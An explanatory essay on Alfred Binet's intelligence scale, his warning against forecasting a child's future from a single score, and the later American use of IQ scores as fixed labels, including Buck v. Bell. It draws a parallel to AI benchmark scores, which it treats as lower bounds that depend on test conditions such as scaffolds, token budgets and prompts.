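# Binet's warning about test scores, and whether AI benchmark results show the limits of a model

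## How did Binet's scale work, and how does an AI benchmark work?

The Binet-Simon scale was a series of short tests for children. Alfred Binet, a French psychologist, and Théodore Simon, a physician, published it in 1905 to help decide which Paris schoolchildren needed special classes, and in 1908 they rearranged it by age. They held that a result described a child's present state and did not predict the child's future, though many later users treated the results as fixed limits. AI researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a grading rule. They face a related question about whether failing most of a benchmark shows what a model is unable to do, or only what it did in that run.

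### The commission and the thirty tests

In October 1904 the French Minister of Public Instruction appointed a commission, which included Binet, to study how children then called "defective" could benefit from schooling. The commission decided that a child should be placed in a special class only after a pedagogical and medical examination certified that the child's intelligence was too low to benefit from ordinary lessons to an average degree. It did not specify how to carry out the examination.

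Binet and Simon set out to give doctors a common measure of intelligence. Their papers, which appeared in English as *The Development of Intelligence in Children* (1916), begin with the inconsistent diagnoses that doctors made without one. Dr Blin, a physician at the Vaucluse asylum, described a child who arrived with four certificates, each giving a different diagnosis: imbecile, idiot, feeble-minded and degenerate. "Idiot", "imbecile" and "moron" were clinical terms of the time for three grades of low intelligence, from lowest to highest. The French word for the highest grade was *débile*, for which the American editors coined "moron", from the Greek for foolish.

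The 1905 series has thirty tests in rough order of difficulty. In the first, the examiner moves a lighted match in front of the child and watches whether the eyes follow. In the fourth, the examiner presents half a bar of chocolate and a cube of white wood of about the same size, to see whether the child can tell food from wood by sight. Normal two-year-olds could pass the first six tests, according to Henry Minton (1998), a psychologist who wrote an introduction to the 1905 paper. In later tests, the child compares lines and weights and repeats three digits. In the last, the child explains the difference between two abstract words, such as boredom and weariness.

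Binet's *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* (1905) also describes how to run the session. It should last no more than twenty minutes, at about two minutes per test. It should take place in a quiet room, with someone the child knows sitting nearby in silence. The examiner has to encourage the child without giving hints, which Binet thought was difficult. The child does not read or write anything, because the aim was to measure judgment independently of schooling.

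### The 1908 scale and its scoring rule

The thirty tests were in order but not firmly tied to ages. In the 1908 version, Binet and Simon sorted the tests into groups for each age from three to thirteen, with three to eight tests in a group. A three-year-old was expected to repeat two digits and give a family name, a seven-year-old to copy a diamond and count thirteen sous (small coins), and a ten-year-old to recite the months. The same picture could be used at three ages. A child who only listed the people and things in it answered at the level of a three-year-old, a child who described the scene at the level of a seven-year-old, and a child who interpreted it ("a prisoner") at the level of a twelve-year-old. Binet and Simon used trials in Paris schools to place each test at the age where the majority of children passed it, and Minton gives the threshold as 75 percent.

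They used the passes and failures to work out a mental level, the age whose tests a child passes, whatever the child's real age. (American testers preferred "mental age", which, as Minton points out, implied an ordered progression Binet had not intended.) The starting level is "the highest age at which he passes all the tests", with one failure allowed at that age. The child then gains one year for passing at least five tests above that level, or two years for passing at least ten.

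René T., a boy of seven, for example, passed seven of the eight tests for his age, missing only the one on coins because he did not know the five-franc piece. That gave him a starting level of seven. He also passed three tests for age eight, four for age nine and one for age ten. These eight extra passes were enough to add one year but not two, so his mental level was eight and Binet and Simon marked him +1. A second boy of about seven, from the same school, failed every test for his age. Binet and Simon went back to the tests for age three, worked upward, and arrived at a level of five, or −2.

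These numbers depend a good deal on convention. René repeated five figures correctly in one of three tries, which the scale counts as a pass. If it required two successes, he would have failed that test. In 1911 Binet also changed how the level was calculated. The revised scale had five tests for each age, and each pass above the starting level now added a fifth of a year. Binet gives the example of an eight-year-old who passes every test for age six and eight tests beyond it, for a level of 6 + 8/5, or 7.6. The 1908 rule gives 7 for the same passes. Binet and Simon called their rule arbitrary and wrote that a different one might have led to quite different results.

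Binet and Simon identified children who might need a special class by subtracting each child's mental level from their age. Of 203 Paris pupils, 103 were exactly at the level of their age. A lag of one year was so common that Binet and Simon attached no meaning to it. A lag of two years occurred in about 7% of children, and they treated it as grounds for asking whether the child was subnormal. The mental level also determined the clinical grade: idiocy up to two years, imbecility from two to seven, and moronity from eight. A nine-year-old girl whom they call Lay. was four years behind, so she had a mental level of five and fell in the class of imbecility. They expressly limited this diagnosis to the present moment. The intelligence quotient, which is the ratio of mental level to age, came later and was not Binet's.

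### What goes into a benchmark score

Much like Binet's scale, a benchmark has a list of tasks, a rule for marking each answer, and a total, usually the percentage of correct answers. It has no age groups, so the percentage by itself measures a model against the tasks rather than against a population.

GPQA-Diamond is a simple case, with 198 multiple-choice science questions and four options for each. SWE-bench Verified is closer to real programming work. It has 500 tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, and each task pairs a software project with a report of a problem in it. The model has to find the right files and change them. The evaluator then runs unit tests, small programs that check whether the code now behaves as it should, and the model earns the point if it does. Ninety-three software developers vetted the tasks, with three checking each one, but the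 research organisation Epoch AI has estimated on its page *SWE-bench Verified* that 5 to 10 percent of them contain errors, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The benchmark is still a useful example because Epoch has published nearly everything that goes into a score on it.

The test conditions of a run are everything about it except the model itself. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch's instructions to the model (the prompt) describe the fault, list the available tools and forbid changes to the project's own tests. The tools let the model run commands and edit files. A scaffold is the software around the model that gives it these tools, memory and a way to work in steps. Epoch's standard scaffold is a simple loop in which the model takes one action, sees the result, is reminded how much of its allowance is left, and takes the next action.

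Each model has a token budget, which is the most text, counted in tokens (word pieces), that it may read and write while attempting a task. Epoch allows two million tokens per task, plus twenty million for rereading text that the system has already stored. A model that exceeds this budget has to submit its work as it stands. Epoch also cuts off the internet and deletes the later history of each project, because that history contains the human programmers' solution.

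A model's score also depends on the number of attempts it gets and how they are counted. An evaluator can average the results of several attempts at a task, or count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. If a model solves a task 30 percent of the time and its attempts are independent, its average score on that task will be about 30 percent under the first method. Under the second, with five attempts, it has a 1 − 0.7⁵ chance of solving the task, or about 83 percent. Binet and Simon used the second method when they let René pass with one success in three attempts.

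Such choices sometimes matter very little. *Why benchmarking is hard*, in Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter, compares four widely used programs for running GPQA-Diamond and finds that they use different prompts and, in some cases, allow different amounts of randomness in the answers. In its tests, varying those settings for one model moved the average score between 74 and 80 percent, a spread that chance alone could explain because the benchmark has only 198 questions. The effect was larger on SWE-bench Verified, where switching only the scaffold changed the result by up to 11 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

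Epoch saw something similar when it upgraded its scaffold, computing environments and token limits in February 2026. It reran key models, and their scores improved significantly. The models had not changed, so the old scores had partly measured the old setup. Epoch's main chart now leaves out the older results.

Even the list of tasks can differ between scores on the same benchmark. Epoch runs 484 of the 500 SWE-bench tasks because the rest do not work reliably on its machines; OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Other differences cannot be detected from the score alone. The Gradient Updates writers found that one company hosting an OpenAI model was not receiving the setting for how long the model should reason, so "low", "medium" and "high" effort all produced the same performance.

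There is no settled practice for handling all this. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". Until they do, a claim like "model M scores 60 percent" is incomplete without the test conditions, because the score depends on both the model and the conditions. If the conditions change, the model has to be tested again.

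### Three readings of a score

Evaluators who want to know what a model is capable of try to get its best performance on a task through prompts, tools, budget or further training. This is called elicitation. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of ten governments' AI evaluation bodies, argues that a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model could do with a good one. The guidance also recommends trying out prompts on one part of the benchmark and taking the final score from another. Otherwise, an evaluator may end up with a prompt that helps only with the questions it was tried on.

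Any test score, a child's or a model's, can be interpreted in three ways: as a record of what the child or model did on this occasion, as evidence about what they could do under other conditions, or as a judgment about what they can never do.

In his reading test, René read a short passage with difficulty and then remembered nothing of it. That result accurately describes what he did that day. There was good reason to expect him to do better after more teaching, because he had been at the school for only four or five months, and Binet and Simon attributed most of his failures on the harder tests to lack of instruction. Nothing in the session supports the further claim that he would never be able to read a passage and recall it.

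The distinction can be stated a little more exactly for models. If S(m, c) is the score of model m under test conditions c, one run under conditions c₀ gives S(m, c₀). Leaving aside luck and cheating, this score is a lower bound on what the model can do, because the model has reached that level and may be able to exceed it. One higher score under other conditions is enough to show that it can. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, applies this to token budgets, concluding that a test with too small a budget underestimates how hard a task the model can manage.

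An upper limit is a number U that a model's score cannot exceed under a stated range of conditions, so that S(m, c) ≤ U for every c in the range. One run cannot establish this limit, and a hundred runs cannot either unless there is some reason to think the model would score no higher under the untried conditions.

The field's vocabulary can be confusing here. NAAIMES describes measuring the "upper bound" of a model's capability by adjusting prompts over successive runs. This search produces the best score anyone has found so far, which is a lower bound in the terms above, though a better one than the first run gave.

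The most important words in the definition of an upper limit are "a stated range". Repeated runs could support the fairly modest claim that a model will not get past 60 percent with this scaffold and this budget. The claim that no prompt, tool, budget or further training would ever get it past 60 percent also covers conditions that nobody has tried, including some not yet invented.

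## What did Binet warn against?

Popular accounts usually credit Binet with a warning about his own tests. According to a photo caption in a Macmillan psychology textbook, he "did not believe that he was measuring innate ability". This is mostly wrong, because in 1905 and 1908 he and Simon wrote that children have a natural intelligence and that the scale could bring it to light. The Hechinger Report, an American education news outlet, describes him as adamant that the tests could not determine how much progress a pupil could make in the long term. This is nearly right but makes him sound firmer than he was. In the same papers, he and Simon wrote that a mental level describes a child now, and that they did not know how to forecast from it.

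### 1905: a diagnosis of the present

At the start of the paper that introduced the thirty tests, Binet and Simon wrote that they wanted to know whether a child was normal or "retarded", the usual word then for a child whose development lagged. For that purpose, they said, the examiner should study the child's condition "at the time and that only". They set aside the child's past, including whether the child was born with the condition or acquired it. They also would not "establish or prepare a prognosis", and they left open whether the retardation was curable "or even improvable".

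These lines mainly set out what the paper covers, though they can sound like an argument for hope. In the next paragraphs, Binet and Simon also excluded unstable children, people who were losing abilities they once had, and any study of the special talents of children with low intelligence. They left the question unanswered, so these lines don't commit them to either answer.

Binet and Simon had little basis for forecasting how a child would develop, because they did not claim to know what low intelligence was. They thought a fifteen-year-old who was just beginning to speak resembled a three-year-old only in part. In many cases, the older child's development had probably gone off course as well as stopped early. Some of these children remembered songs well or had mechanical ability.

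A passage a few pages later is very hard to reconcile with the textbook caption. "It is the intelligence alone that we seek to measure," Binet and Simon wrote. They wanted the level of the child's "natural intelligence", so they told the examiner to treat the child as "a complete ignoramus" who could neither read nor write. They believed they had succeeded in disregarding everything the child had learned. In a 2021 book quoted by The Hechinger Report, Derek Briggs, a measurement researcher at the University of Colorado Boulder, similarly says that Binet intended the tests to be insensitive to what a child had acquired through instruction.

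Believing in natural intelligence is consistent with refusing to predict a child's future intelligence. Similarly, a doctor can measure a girl's height, think that height is largely inherited, and still decline to say how tall she will be at twenty.

In their 1905 papers, Binet and Simon warned against labelling children mistakenly. They wrote that membership of a special class "can never be a mark of distinction", so children who do not belong there "must be spared the record" (quoted in Clauser, Clauser and Clauser, 2025, in *The History of Educational Measurement*). To reduce such mistakes, they wanted a medical examination and a check of school knowledge alongside the psychological tests.

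### 1908: what goes into a result

By 1908 Binet and Simon no longer claimed that their tests excluded everything a child had learned. They wrote that a result depends on four things: "the intelligence pure and simple"; knowledge picked up outside school, which some children acquire early; school learning, which children acquire at a fixed time; and language, which a child gets partly from school and partly from the family.

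They arrived at this list by looking at which tests children passed ahead of their age. Naming the days of the week was a test for age nine, but they met many six-year-olds in nursery schools who could do it because a parent or teacher had taught them. No child was early at counting backward from twenty, which they attributed to schooling. The harder comprehension questions also had no early passes, since a bright child who did not know an expression such as *prendre parti* (roughly, to take a side) could not answer. Recalling the facts in a passage depended more on how easily a child read than on memory.

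Children often passed other tests early, such as putting weights in order, defining abstract words and interpreting pictures. Binet and Simon thought these tests depended less on a child's surroundings and so better showed "spontaneous intelligence". Older children also failed the weights test unusually often. This puzzled Binet and Simon, who concluded that the test drew on a separate ability.

Two children could therefore reach the same mental level with different mixtures of the four ingredients. René T., for instance, failed the coin test because of a missing piece of knowledge.

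Binet and Simon still believed in native intelligence. They asked whether the scale was unfair to a very intelligent child with little schooling, and answered, "We do not think so." They expected such a child to do well at repeating figures, cutting paper, ordering weights and interpreting pictures, and said the examiner could give little weight to the tests that resembled schoolwork. They were pleased that the tests could "free a beautiful native intelligence from the trammels of the school". The four ingredients gave them a reason to look closely at which tests a child had passed, but they hoped to separate native intelligence from the other three.

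Clauser and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the 1908 and 1911 papers, that "they are not tests of innate intelligence". This is correct about what affects the results, as Binet and Simon had already conceded, but harder to accept as a description of what they were trying to measure. Clauser and colleagues themselves report that Binet and Simon revised the scale partly to remove tests that were especially sensitive to education, which would be odd unless they hoped to get closer to measuring something that education did not produce. The revision did not remove every outside influence. In 1911 Binet and Simon discussed other researchers' finding that many children scored well above their age, and suggested that these children came from more affluent homes.

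### Germaine and the twenty-five children

Two cases from 1908 show what Binet and Simon thought the scale was good for. Germaine was eleven, and her parents had moved from Paris to the neighbouring town of Levallois-Perret. The head of a girls' school there turned her away, claiming the school was full. According to Binet and Simon, the real reason was that Germaine was at least three years behind in her schoolwork. She read almost syllable by syllable and misspelled most of a dictated sentence. Asked how many apples she would have left if she had 19 and ate 6, she said 12, which Binet and Simon called inexact but reasonable. On paper she added instead of subtracting and got 25.

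Germaine also had a lively, mischievous manner, which made them doubt that her intelligence was low. She was scarcely a year behind on the scale, which they considered insignificant, and they judged her intelligence normal. This conclusion depends on the scale measuring something other than schoolwork, because another test of her reading and arithmetic could not have shown that her intelligence was normal.

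Germaine was probably not a rare exception. In the same paper, Binet and Simon list the results of fourteen pupils who were all three years behind at school. On the scale, their lags ranged from one to five years, and four pupils were only one year behind. Binet and Simon stressed how large these lags were, but by their own rule those four results were unremarkable.

The second case concerns 25 children who had moved to other institutions after being admitted to the Sainte-Anne asylum in Paris. Binet or Simon tested them all. Three were at the level of their age and two were a year ahead. Doctors had recorded "mental debility" for two of the first three. The third, a seven-year-old boy called T., had a certificate describing him as an idiot who had furious rages, wished to bite, and could not read or write. Binet and Simon replied that normal children of seven cannot read or write either.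 A doctor had classed one of the two advanced children as a moron.

They complained that the doctors had misjudged these five children's intelligence and had no way of finding out. They did not argue that all five should go home, because they thought a child of normal intelligence might still need confinement for epilepsy or dangerous impulses. Five cases in 25 show that such errors occurred, but the group is too small to show how common they were.

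For both Germaine and these five, a good test result overturned an unfavorable judgment. This inference is fairly safe because a child who passes a test has shown they can pass it, whatever the school record or medical certificate suggests. Binet and Simon were more careful with poor results. They wrote, "in the most emphatic manner", that the scale alone could not establish that a child was subnormal. They did not suspect a child who kept up with lessons, even one who did badly on the tests. They required a child to be seriously behind both at school and on the scale before placement in a special class. When teachers proposed some twenty pupils for such a class, Binet and Simon sent three of them to an ordinary school because they were only one year behind on the scale.

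### "The prognosis is reserved"

The 1908 paper also has the clearest statement about a child's future. After assigning children to the clinical grades, Binet and Simon wrote that someone who is an imbecile today may become a moron with age, or may remain an imbecile for life. They wrote, "One knows nothing of that; the prognosis is reserved."

The way they defined the grades gives this warning substance. A grade depends on the mental level a child has reached, so a slow child can still move up. Lay., the nine-year-old girl, had a level of five. If her level rose by only half a year each year, it would reach eight when she was fifteen, and she would pass from the grade of imbecile to that of moron, though she would then be seven years behind instead of four. If her level stopped at seven, she would stay in the grade of imbecile. A single session when she was nine could not show which would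 happen, because it measured her level but not how fast it was changing.

Binet and Simon wanted to find out how children in each of the three grades develop, and what an examiner can predict from a given lag at a given age. They called these investigations "of prime importance" and explained that nobody had been able to carry them out without a way of measuring mental development, which the scale was supposed to provide. They therefore objected to prognosis in 1908 because the evidence did not exist yet. That objection does not rule out a forecast once somebody has followed enough children.

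Binet and Simon had some evidence that low intelligence was more than delayed development. They counted the absurd answers that children gave during the tests. Thirteen subnormal pupils aged nine to twelve averaged about three each, while ten normal nine-year-olds averaged less than half an answer. Binet and Simon concluded that the subnormal pupils lacked sound judgment as well as maturity. The distinction matters for predicting a child's progress, because a child who is only delayed may catch up, while one with a further defect may not. But they wondered whether immaturity might cause the unsound judgment in some cases, and left the question for later study.

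Binet and Simon were much less reserved about adults. They studied twenty adults they regarded as mentally defective, all from the working class of the Paris region and living in institutions. None scored above the level of a nine- or ten-year-old. They wrote that the scale therefore allowed them to raise before these people "a barrier that they could never pass". It consisted of six tests, including ordering weights, finding rhymes and making a sentence from three given words. None of the twenty passed more than two, and Binet and Simon proposed four passes as the mark of a normal adult.

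The word "never" makes a prognosis, and Binet and Simon offered no follow-up of the twenty to support it. They probably used it because they thought adults had finished developing. They discussed children separately, as still "in the course of mental development", and withheld a prognosis for them. Even for adults they hedged the line in other ways. They would not apply it outside the working class of the Paris region, and they thought that a peasant who was normal in the fields might count as a moron in the city. They also suggested measuring a backward person's level before and after treatment to see whether the treatments of the day worked, which would be pointless if the level could not change.

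Binet and Simon also imagined some uses for the scale that involve judging what people will be able to do. They wanted the army to test recruits to avoid enlisting young men who were unable to learn drill. They daydreamed about an "ideal city" where everyone worked according to known aptitudes. For schoolchildren, they held that a present level limits what is worth teaching now, writing that "all precocious instruction is lost time". Their example was the date, which nursery schools taught to children who would not take it in before the age of nine. This limit is temporary, since the same child could learn the same thing a few years later.

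### 1909: the protest against "brutal pessimism"

Binet's most quoted lines come from *Les idées modernes sur les enfants* ("Modern ideas about children"; Binet, 1910), a survey of research on education first published in 1909. In it he complained of a common prejudice against the idea that intelligence can be educated. Some teachers took literally the proverb that when one is stupid, it is for a long time, and said in front of pupils that a child would never amount to anything. Binet recalled that an examiner once told him he would never have a philosophical mind, after he mixed up the name of a Greek philosopher with that of a character in a French classic, and he commented, "Never! What a big word!"

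He added that some recent philosophers seemed to support such verdicts by asserting that a person's intelligence is a fixed quantity that nobody can increase. "We must protest and react against this brutal pessimism," he wrote, and promised to show that it had no foundation. He was criticizing these teachers and philosophers, not testers who misused his scale. In the English translation that The Hechinger Report quotes, teachers in general seem to accept the proverb indiscriminately. The French is slightly milder, because Binet attributed this to *des maîtres sans critique*, teachers who lack critical judgment.

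Binet's first argument came from experiments on practice. One learner who used a typewriter for an hour a day went from 300 words an hour to 1,100 in 56 days. Binet reported that every well-made experiment of this kind had shown improvement. He reasoned that intelligence combines many small functions, such as observation and retention, and that because each grows with practice, the whole must grow too. He concluded that a person can become "literally more intelligent" than before, though he admitted that this was highly probable, not certain. Faster typing does not show better judgment, and the argument assumes that gains in separate skills add up to a gain in intelligence as a whole.

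In the same passage, Binet wrote that progress is usually large at first, then shrinks until even great effort adds practically nothing. At that point one has reached one's limit, "for there is one, that is incontestable", and it differs from person to person and from one function to another. Binet therefore held that intelligence can increase, but not indefinitely. He argued that teachers had no right to assume a struggling pupil had already reached the limit. Yet he could be harsh himself, and early in the book he described the lowest-ranked students at a college for teachers as heavy natures who would have been better placed behind a plough.

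Binet thought the new special classes had made it certain, rather than just probable, that children who had fallen behind could improve. Each class had about fifteen pupils and admitted only children who were three years behind despite regular attendance. The teachers spoke so that the pupils could understand, taught a few elementary things, and repeated a lesson when someone had not followed it. After a year the children made fewer mistakes in dictations of equal difficulty and solved arithmetic problems they could not solve before. Because Binet distrusted his own enthusiasm, he asked a school head to measure progress independently every six months, and the results confirmed the improvement.

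To show the size of the gain, he described a class that enters three years behind and is two years behind a year later, having covered two years of work in one. He supposed that without the special class the lag would have grown to perhaps three and a half years. His estimate of the class's benefit depends heavily on this supposition, because he had no comparison group of similar children who stayed in ordinary classes.

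The classes also practised what Binet called mental orthopedics. He explained that these exercises were meant to strengthen attention, memory, judgment and will, much as physical orthopedics straightens a crooked spine. He and Simon had already mentioned them in 1908, when they wrote that such children "must learn how to learn". In the game of statues, the whole class froze at a signal and held still, at first for a few seconds and later for a minute. The first attempt ended in laughter, but the children eventually asked to play it. They also carried brimming bowls of water from table to table without spilling, and made as many dots on paper as they could in ten seconds. They squeezed a dynamometer, which measures grip strength, and the teacher plotted the class's weekly total on the wall.

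In another exercise, pupils looked at a board with nine objects on it for five seconds and then wrote down all the names from memory. After training, two thirds of one class could do it. When visiting members of parliament tried it, they did much worse than the children. Binet explained that the visitors had not taken the children's intensive training into account. The story shows the power of practice, but it also shows that a trained child can beat an adult at a particular task without being more intelligent.

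Binet expected a version of this objection, that he had increased the children's instruction and not their intelligence. He answered that these children had been unable to benefit from ordinary lessons because of weak attention or understanding, and that now they were learning. He wrote that it would be extremely difficult to find out how much of the gain was instruction and how much was intelligence, and perhaps useless to ask. In practical terms, the classes had increased "what constitutes the intelligence of a schoolchild", which he defined as the capacity to learn and to absorb instruction.

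That is a reasonable answer for a teacher, but it changes the meaning of "intelligence." A year earlier, Binet and Simon had carefully distinguished this capacity, which they called the scholastic faculty, from the intelligence their scale measured. The progress Binet described in the special classes was in schoolwork and in the exercises themselves. He did not report that the children's mental levels had risen faster than before. What he reported in 1909 is a good reason to teach children whom others had given up on, but much weaker evidence that teaching raises native intelligence.

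### Gould's Binet and the historians

Many English-speaking readers get the popular account of Binet from *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's attack on the measurement of intelligence. In a passage that The Hechinger Report quotes, Gould wrote that the scale was meant to identify children in order to help them, "not to label in order to limit". He added that some children might be innately incapable of normal achievement, but that all could improve with help. Later retellings often leave out the first half of that sentence. In Gould's account, unlike in the textbook caption, Binet accepts that children may differ by nature.

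In *Vices et vertus de S. J. Gould*, Larivée (2002) accuses Gould of sorting researchers into good ones, such as Binet, and bad ones, such as the American testers Henry Goddard and Lewis Terman. Larivée checked the texts Gould cited and found selective quotations, omissions, false accusations and some historical distortions. This criticism is of Gould's book as a whole, so it does not show whether he was wrong about Binet in particular.

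On that narrower point, Gould's summary matches what Binet wrote in some years better than in others. "All could improve with help" is close to what Binet argued in 1909. It goes further than the 1905 paper, which left open whether improvement was possible, and the 1908 paper, in which some children might stay at the same grade for life. The contrast between helping and labelling fits Germaine's case very well. It fits less well with Binet and Simon's effort to redefine "idiot", "imbecile" and "moron" so that doctors could apply the words more consistently, or with their hope of keeping unsuitable recruits out of the army.

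Briggs told The Hechinger Report that Binet cared about what to do next for an individual pupil and would have greatly objected to using IQ tests to rank people first, second, third and fourth. The 1908 cases strongly support the first claim. The second is more doubtful, because Binet and Simon described their own scale in 1905 as "a hierarchy among diverse intelligences", though they denied that it was strictly a measure. They wanted to know whether one person stood above another and by how many degrees. Briggs is guessing at what Binet would have thought of later ranking schemes, though the guess may be right.

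In *The Measure of Merit*, a history of ideas about talent in France and the United States, Carson argues that Americans gradually embraced the idea of intelligence as IQ, while the French consistently valued expert judgment above such numbers. Binet and Simon's procedure fits the French pattern, because an examiner weighed the mental level alongside the school record and the medical findings. If Carson is right, the caution lay partly in the institutions around the test and not only in Binet's intentions, so an American school could adopt the tests without it.

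Binet and Simon warned against forecasting a child's future from the child's present level, which is a narrower warning than the popular one. They did not deny that native intelligence exists or that a careful examiner could assess it, and Binet was sure that everyone has a limit. In 1908 they said they were withholding the forecast because nobody had yet measured how such children develop. That reason would hold only until somebody retested the same children over the years and compared the results.

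## How did the scores become permanent labels, and how much do human scores change?

Within eight years of the 1908 paper, American psychologists had retested hundreds of children and decided they could make the forecast Binet and Simon had withheld. They drew conclusions about whole lives from retests that covered a few years. Other researchers have since given the same people the same test at eleven and again at ninety. Childhood scores predict later ones fairly well, but scores still change substantially.

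### Goddard and the sixteen-page pamphlet

Henry Goddard ran a laboratory for research on "feeble-mindedness" at the Training School in Vineland, New Jersey. In his introduction to the English edition of Binet and Simon's papers, he recalls searching the literature for anything useful and missing the 1905 tests. He learned of them in Brussels in 1908. When he first read the scale arranged by age, he thought it "too easy, too simple" and put the article aside for some weeks. Then he tried it at Vineland and found that it sorted the children much as the institution had from experience.

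That agreement convinced him. It was fair evidence that the scale could do in a short session what took staff months, but it was no evidence of how the children would turn out.

Goddard's laboratory condensed the 90-page 1908 paper into a 16-page pamphlet, and by 1916 it had distributed 22,000 copies and 88,000 record forms. The full English translation came out only that year. Goddard blamed the abridgement for his critics' misunderstandings. It can't have helped testers either, since they could work out a mental age from the pamphlet and a form without reading Binet and Simon's long discussion of what goes into one. But lack of access is only part of the explanation, because the people who made the boldest claims had read Binet closely.

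One of them was Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford University, who summarised Goddard's retests in *The Measurement of Intelligence* (1916). Goddard tested 352 "feeble-minded" children at Vineland three years in a row. Mental age did not change in 109 of the children, changed by no more than two fifths of a year in 232, and rose by as much as a year in 22. These groups add up to 363, not 352, so at least one figure is wrong. Terman took the results as proof that such people stop developing and then test at the same level year after year. He presumed that the 22 were younger and still growing, but he gave no ages.

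Goddard also retested 464 ordinary schoolchildren for three years. About half made normal progress or better, and most of the others made somewhat less.

### Stern's quotient and Terman's forecast

The German psychologist William Stern introduced the intelligence quotient in 1912. He divided a child's mental age by their real age, because a lag of two years is serious at four and much less so at twelve. Stern explains in *The Theory of the Constancy of Intelligence* that he was looking for "a kind of intellectual constant" that would describe a person whatever their age. American testers multiplied the result by 100. René T., who was seven and had a mental level of eight, would have had an IQ of 114, and Lay., who was nine and had a mental level of five, would have had an IQ of 56.

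Terman's book presented the Stanford revision of the Binet-Simon scale, which he had tried on about a thousand American children. He dedicated the book to Binet's memory. He claimed that a child's IQ "remains relatively constant", that it mainly reflects "original endowment", and that testers can use it to predict the child's later development with fair accuracy. He wrote that about 2 percent of schoolchildren would never pass the level of an average child of eleven or twelve, "however long they live". The age-graded scale was eight years old, so nobody had yet used it to follow a child into middle age.

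His first argument for constancy was that IQs were spread out in much the same way at every age from five to fourteen. This does not show that any child's IQ stays the same, because the spread can stay the same while children change places within it. Stern, discussing a critic named Peters, conceded that the average IQ must also be 100 at every age if the tester has assigned the tests to the right ages. Stern concluded that only repeated tests of the same child could settle the matter.

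Terman had some evidence from repeated tests that children's scores changed little over a few years. He retested a mixed group of children after two to four years and found that their IQs differed by 4 percent on average, and by 8 percent at most. The German psychologist Otto Bobertag retested 83 normal children after a year and found a correlation of .95 between the two results.

The claim about inborn endowment had much weaker support. Children from the higher social classes had an average IQ of 107 and those from the lower classes 93, and Terman attributed most of the difference to heredity. He acknowledged that the crucial experiment would be to move many very young children from poor homes into good ones, and that nobody had done this on a large scale. As evidence, he instead used twenty orphans, most of them from very poor homes, who had spent a few years in a well-run orphanage. All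 but three tested below average. He had no scores from before they arrived and no comparison group of similar children who had stayed at home, so he could not tell whether the orphanage had raised their IQs. Constant scores would not have proved that IQ was inborn either, since most children's surroundings also stay fairly constant.

Terman used two children to show what a test could predict. X, a boy from a cultured home, had an IQ of about 75 at eight and 73 three years later. Terman wrote that X would never be an efficient worker or a responsible citizen, but the two tests covered only three years of his childhood. Z, a girl from a poor and illiterate family, tested at a mental age of eleven when she was nine. Her school moved her up a grade because of the result, and at fourteen she was doing well in high school. As with Germaine, a good score gave her an opportunity she might otherwise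 have missed because of her background. But since the school acted on the score, her later success is not an independent check of the forecast.

By 1925, Stern had seen the American retests and thought they supported his view. He reported that a child's IQ was as likely as not to change by more than five points, and that the chance of a fifteen-point change was about one in twenty. He considered the IQ constant enough for practical purposes. He also thought the Americans overvalued it, because interests, will and special talents shape what a person does with a given level of intelligence. He believed a low IQ made it very likely that some schools and professions were out of reach, but that a high IQ was a much poorer guide to what someone would achieve.

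### The Army tests and Carrie Buck

In 1917 and 1918, psychologists led by Robert Yerkes, including Goddard and Terman, tested about 1.7 million US Army recruits. Binet and Simon had also wanted armies to test recruits, but their method required an examiner to sit with one person at a time. The Army gave most of its tests to roomfuls of men, with separate versions for those who could and could not read English. Group testing took less of the examiners' time per man, but it left out most of their judgment.

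Terman had predicted that testing would bring tens of thousands of "high-grade defectives" under the surveillance of society and eventually curtail their reproduction. In 1924 Virginia passed a law that allowed the state to sterilise people in its institutions. Officials at the Virginia Colony for the Epileptic and Feebleminded chose Carrie Buck for a test case to secure the law. According to *Buck v. Bell*, an exhibition by the University of Virginia's Claude Moore Health Sciences Library, she had become pregnant when a relative of her foster parents raped her, and her foster parents committed her to the Colony shortly after she had the child, but nobody raised the rape in court.

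Albert Priddy, the Colony's superintendent, gave eighteen-year-old Carrie Buck a mental age of nine in his *Statement of Evidence before Board of Directors* (1924) and placed her in the lowest grade of the moron class. Harry Laughlin, a eugenicist who had never met the family, repeated the figure in a written deposition, *Analysis of the Hereditary Nature of Carrie Buck*. He named the Stanford revision as the test and listed the figure beside accusations of immorality and untruthfulness. Carrie's mother, Emma, had a mental age of seven years and eleven months, one month short of the moron grade.

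Carrie's daughter, Vivian, was about six months old when a eugenics fieldworker had a coin passed in front of her face. Her eyes did not follow it, and he took this as a sign of low intelligence. The task was much like the lighted match in the 1905 tests, but this result helped support a claim about three generations of her family.

Carrie's lawyer had once sat on the Colony's board, and he called no witnesses. In May 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld the law by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough," although by Priddy's own classification Carrie was not an imbecile. The Colony sterilised her that October.

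The mental ages were only part of the cause of this outcome. Priddy already wanted the law, and much of the evidence was gossip about the family's morals. But the scores made a judgment about poor and unmarried women look like a measurement. A single mental age cannot show whether a condition is permanent, let alone whether it is inherited. A school can move a child out of a special class if the child improves, but Virginia could not reverse Carrie Buck's sterilization.

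### The five boys of the rue Grange-aux-Belles

Binet and Simon's papers include a small retest that gave reason to be careful about single scores. A colleague, Jeanjean, gave five nine-year-olds at a Paris school 22 or 23 tests each on 26 April 1910, and tested them again on 10 May. The second time, the five children together passed 14 tests they had failed before and failed two they had passed.

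By the 1911 scoring rule, passing two more tests raised a child's mental level by about five months. For a nine-year-old, that is a gain of four or five IQ points in two weeks. The children improved because they had read the same passage twice and remembered more of it, not because they had grown five months more intelligent. One of them said 54 words in three minutes the first time and 79 the second. A boy called Allain, whom Binet had tested two years earlier, still remembered that the answer to the question about change was 16 sous.

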